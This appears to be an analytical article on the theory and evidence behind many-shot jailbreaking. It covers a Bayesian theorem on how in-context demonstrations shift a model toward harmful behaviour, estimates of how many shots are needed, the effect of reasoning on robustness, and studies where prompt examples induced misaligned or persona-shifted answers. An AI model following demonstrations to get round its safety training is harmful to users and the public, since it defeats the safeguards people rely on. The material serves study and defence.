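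The theorem doesn't require the model to pass the tests of Bayesian reasoning that several models failed. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and its probability for the next sentence is the ratio of two of these. It follows algebraically that the weights of *H* and *S* obey Bayes' rule exactly. It is uncertain whether a real model can be split into components with the required properties.

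### Why it holds

If we draw *n* sentences from *H*, each adds more than ℓ, on average, to the logarithm of *H*(text)/*S*(text), so the average total exceeds *n*ℓ. At least one text *s* must have a total no smaller than this average, so *S*(*s*)/*H*(*s*) is below *e*^(−*n*ℓ).

After that text, the weight of the safe component relative to the harmful one is the prior odds against *H*, multiplied by this small ratio. Since scores lie between −1 and +1, the model's score can differ from the score of *H* by at most

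2 × [(1−π)/π] × [*S*(*s*)/*H*(*s*)]

When *e*^(−*n*ℓ) equals πε/4, this difference is below ε/2. Solving for *n* gives the formula above. The prior appears inside a logarithm because each extra sentence multiplies the odds.

This argument shows only that one suitable text exists. Wolf and colleagues also show that if the variance of the total evidence grows no faster than σ²*n*, for some constant σ², most sufficiently long texts drawn from *H* work. A random text then succeeds with probability 1−δ if it is longer than both twice the earlier limit and 4σ²/(ℓ²δ).

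They estimated these constants for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, using statements about being agreeable or disagreeable. Nobody can extract the true harmful component from a model, so in its place they used a copy fine-tuned to express the bad trait. They estimated ℓ at about 20 and σ² at about 50. With those values, a random text of about ten sentences has a 95% chance of working, but in their experiment the model's behaviour changed after roughly three.

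An ℓ of 20 is a hundred times the value in the worked example, partly because a sentence has many words that can each favour one component, while a "yes" is a single token. The stand-in was also trained on statements of this kind, which probably inflates the figure. The estimate for the base model was a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues suggest that post-training may lower the prior of bad behaviour while making it easier to distinguish. The changes in the fitted parameters of Llama 3.1 8B match this suggestion.

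If a developer samples *k* answers and shows the user only the best-scoring one, the prompt needed to cause failure grows by (ln *k*)/ℓ. In the worked example, choosing the best of a thousand answers delays failure by about 35 demonstrations, the same as cutting the prior a thousandfold.

### A prior above zero

π can be zero even though a model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, because one value of π has to work for texts of every length. For every *n*, the model must give a run of *n* harmful answers at least π times the probability that *H* gives it. If the ratio of the model's probability to *H*'s approaches zero as *n* grows, no positive π satisfies this condition.

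An extremely small prior on high compliance offers little protection if the learner also considers intermediate rates possible. The Beta(1, 99) learner begins with a probability of only 10⁻⁹⁹ that the assistant says "yes" more than 90% of the time, yet after about 890 demonstrations it predicts "yes" with 90% probability. The demonstrations move its estimate there in small steps through the intermediate rates.

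### Evidence that keeps growing

The theorem assumes that each sentence supplies at least ℓ of evidence, however long the prompt already is. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relax this assumption, letting the evidence from each new sentence shrink as a power of the prompt's length. If that power, the discount exponent *d*, is below 1, the total evidence still grows without limit, as *n*^(1−*d*), and the harmful component eventually dominates.

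The total grows without limit at *d* = 1, though only as the logarithm of *n*, and approaches a finite limit when *d* is greater than 1. In the table, demonstration number *i* is assumed to add 2·*i*^(−*d*) to the log-odds, so the first adds 2.

| Discount exponent *d* | Crossover, π = 10⁻⁶ | Crossover, π = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 shots | 11 shots |
| 0.5 | 18 | 35 |
| 1 | about 560 | about 17,800 |
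| 1.5 | never | never |

In the last row, the total evidence never exceeds 5.2, so the probability of the harmful mode can't rise from one in a million to more than about 0.02%. In that case, a model can resist a prompt of any length if its prior on the harmful mode is small, even if it isn't zero.

The experiments so far don't show that enough demonstrations must always overcome safety training. Bigelow and colleagues assume that *d* is below 1, so in their equation the demonstrations always prevail eventually. On the personality questions they did prevail within 128 shots. That result applies to those questions and models, but it doesn't show that evidence would keep growing for a behaviour that post-training had suppressed much more strongly.

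### No rival that predicts the same demonstrations

The trap mode, in which the assistant refuses after a long run of harmful answers, belongs to the theorem's safe component because it ends in good behaviour. If its prior is τ, the safe component gives the demonstrations at least about τ times as much probability as *H* does, so the evidence for *H* can never exceed about ln(1/τ).

As the prompt grows, the safe component comes to predict the next harmful demonstration as well as *H* does, so the evidence per demonstration falls to zero. This does not contradict the theorem, because the components are no longer distinguishable.

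In theory, a developer can therefore give a model a defence that doesn't weaken as prompts get longer. It is hard to ensure that training produces a general expectation of refusal, rather than one that holds only up to the length of the longest training prompts.

### A ceiling above the threshold

The theorem guarantees only that the model will become as bad as its harmful component, so it is consistent with an offset *K* that keeps the probability of the harmful answer below a given threshold however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

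The condition on *B* also excludes some components altogether. Suppose a harmful answer scores −1 and any other answer +1. A component that complies with 39% of requests then has an average score of +0.22. The theorem requires a negative average, so it doesn't apply to this component. The 39% is the fitted maximum compliance rate for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, though its true rate may be higher. Such a component would still be dangerous, since an attacker could ask several times.

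### A long enough window

A finite context window can prevent a failure that the theorem guarantees with enough demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that their fine-tuned Llama would fail one test at about 256 shots, which would take some 32,000 tokens, but they give the model's window as 8,192. Their fits for the other three tests predict no failure at any length.

This protection lasts only while the context window stays small. At the same 125 tokens per demonstration, a window of 1,000,000 tokens would hold 8,000 demonstrations. A window shorter than the theorem's limit also does not prove a model safe, because the theorem gives a length that is sufficient, and shorter prompts may work too.

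The context window may already contain text that favours the safe component, such as a developer's instructions. Wolf and colleagues prove that the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. By their estimates for Llama 2, it could take about 1.5 harmful sentences to outweigh each sentence of it, but in their experiment an ordinary preset instruction delayed the change by only about one sentence.

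### Models that reason before answering

The theorem concerns what the model writes immediately after the prompt, but since late 2024 many models have written out reasoning before their answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much two early OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned, without training them against the attacks.

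In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while demonstrations in the prompt pushed it towards a wrong answer, such as always giving 42. Adding demonstrations made the attack succeed more often, but for any fixed number of them, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The success rate did not always fall steadily. When the demonstrated answer was seven times the correct one, a little more reasoning at first made the attack work better, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to work out the pattern in the demonstrations.

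The result was less clear for harmful requests. Demonstrations succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% on a reworded version of the requests, and more reasoning did not obviously help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since human judges often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules. That may be right, but the clear result then comes from arithmetic, where the model can check which answer is correct.

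These findings don't contradict the theorem, because Zaremba and colleagues increased the reasoning at a fixed prompt length, while Wolf and colleagues increased the prompt length for a fixed model. If each extra step of reasoning offset only a few demonstrations, both results would hold, and the outcome would depend on whether the reasoning or the prompt could be extended further.

The arithmetic result does suggest that one of the theorem's conditions fails. Text that a model writes itself can't, on average, change the weights of its components. With little reasoning the demonstrations worked, so the harmful component must already have had much of the weight. More reasoning could then drive the success rate to zero only if that component starts giving correct answers once it has reasoned for long enough. The theorem assumes that it never does. (This isn't a proof, because asking a model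 to reason more also changes the distribution it draws from.)

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust with more reasoning. But when attackers had access to the reasoning, more of it made the models consistently less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps most when an attack resembles the model's training data, and so adds most to models that are already robust. If so, reasoning may strengthen safety training but not be able to replace it.

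### What is known about newer models

The studies that fitted a curve to the NLL used models released in 2023 and 2024, so none covers a frontier model from 2026. Outsiders would struggle to produce such a curve because developers often withhold the probabilities it requires. If the model reasons before answering, the probability of "yes" is an average over all the reasoning it might have written, so it can't be computed from a single pass through the model. A developer could estimate it by sampling and report the result in the system card, the safety report published with a new model.

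There is some evidence on the related question of whether a few narrow examples in the prompt can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in the prompt, then asked 64 questions, most of which had nothing to do with either topic.

A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when it treated the examples as an assistant's own behaviour than when it treated the same advice as documents to consult. With documents, the rate was below 1%. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 points for financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. Some smaller open models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

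In Gemini, the effect of the financial examples was strongest at two to eight examples and then weakened as refusals became more common. A two-mode model can't produce that decline, but a model with a trap mode could. The contrast with documents also shows that ℓ isn't a fixed property of a piece of text, because bad advice is evidence about the assistant only if the assistant gave it.

The null results for other models don't show that those models would resist copying the demonstrated behaviour. Spreading to unrelated questions is a harder test than continuing the behaviour, so a model could fail it and still readily copy what it was shown.

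Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave models facts about Hitler's life, each harmless on its own, and measured how behaviour changed with the number of facts. The rate at which Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve, passing 50% at about six facts and nearing 100% by 15. After about ten facts, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions had fallen from about 92 to 53 out of 100. GPT-4.1's rate of identifying as Hitler levelled off at about 90%, and its alignment score remained between 70 and 80 even with 32 facts.

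The same study found no such shift with three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples can elicit a persona only if it is coherent and well represented in the training data, which would mean that π is close to zero for some behaviours. Another possibility is that the examples provided too little evidence for 90 of them to have an effect. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

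They also tested the reverse, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 until it took on the Hitler persona and then filling its prompt with examples of a normal AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment, but after five they recovered only 14%. Either a lower prior for the normal assistant or a drop in the weight of evidence would explain why more training made the persona harder to dislodge. The result is a reason not to assume that demonstrations always overcome training, though longer prompts might still have succeeded.

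### What a forecast is worth

A fitted curve can estimate values between the lengths a researcher has tested. Beyond those lengths, its accuracy depends on whether the same process continues, which the fit can't show. The table gives three versions of the worked example, each with a prior of one in a million and an ℓ of 0.2. In the first, the harmful mode always says "yes" and the safe mode never does. The second adds a trap mode with a prior of one in ten thousand. In the third, the harmful mode says "yes" 95% of the time and the safe mode 0.1% of the time.

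| Model | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 30 shots | Probability of "yes" at 69 shots | At 128 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two modes | 13.6 | 7.8 | 50% | almost 100% |
| With a trap mode | 13.6 | 7.9 | 1% | 1% |
| Safe mode sometimes says "yes" | 6.9 | 6.6 | 47% | 95% |

A researcher who stopped at 30 shots could hardly tell the first two models apart, even though only one of them ever fails. The third would look the safest, because its curve is almost flat up to that point. A power law with no offset, drawn through its values at 1 and 30 shots, would put a 50% chance of harmful compliance at about 10⁷¹ shots, but the model actually reaches it at about 70.

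When the slope is shallow, small errors in the fit can change a forecast a lot, even if the power law is correct. In the test that Ackerman and Panickssery's projection covers, their fitted line for the logarithm of the NLL per token starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.011 with each doubling of the shots. Harmful answers should appear when the line reaches zero (an NLL of 1.0), which takes about nine doublings, or 550 shots. Starting instead from the value they measured at 48 shots gives about 320, closer to their rounded figure of 256. The confidence interval on the slope runs from 0.009 to 0.013, which by itself moves the 550 to anywhere between about 200 and 2,200. If harmful answers appeared at an NLL of 0.95 instead of 1.0, the number of shots needed would grow at least fourfold.

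A forecast of this kind can reasonably support a statement such as "probably not at twice the tested length", but not a claim of either safety or failure at a hundred times that length.

Because a context window is finite, a developer can avoid most of this extrapolation by testing up to the window's limit. For a model that answers without reasoning, Anthropic's single-pass method would measure the yes/no curve up to about 25,000 shots in a 1,000,000-token window.
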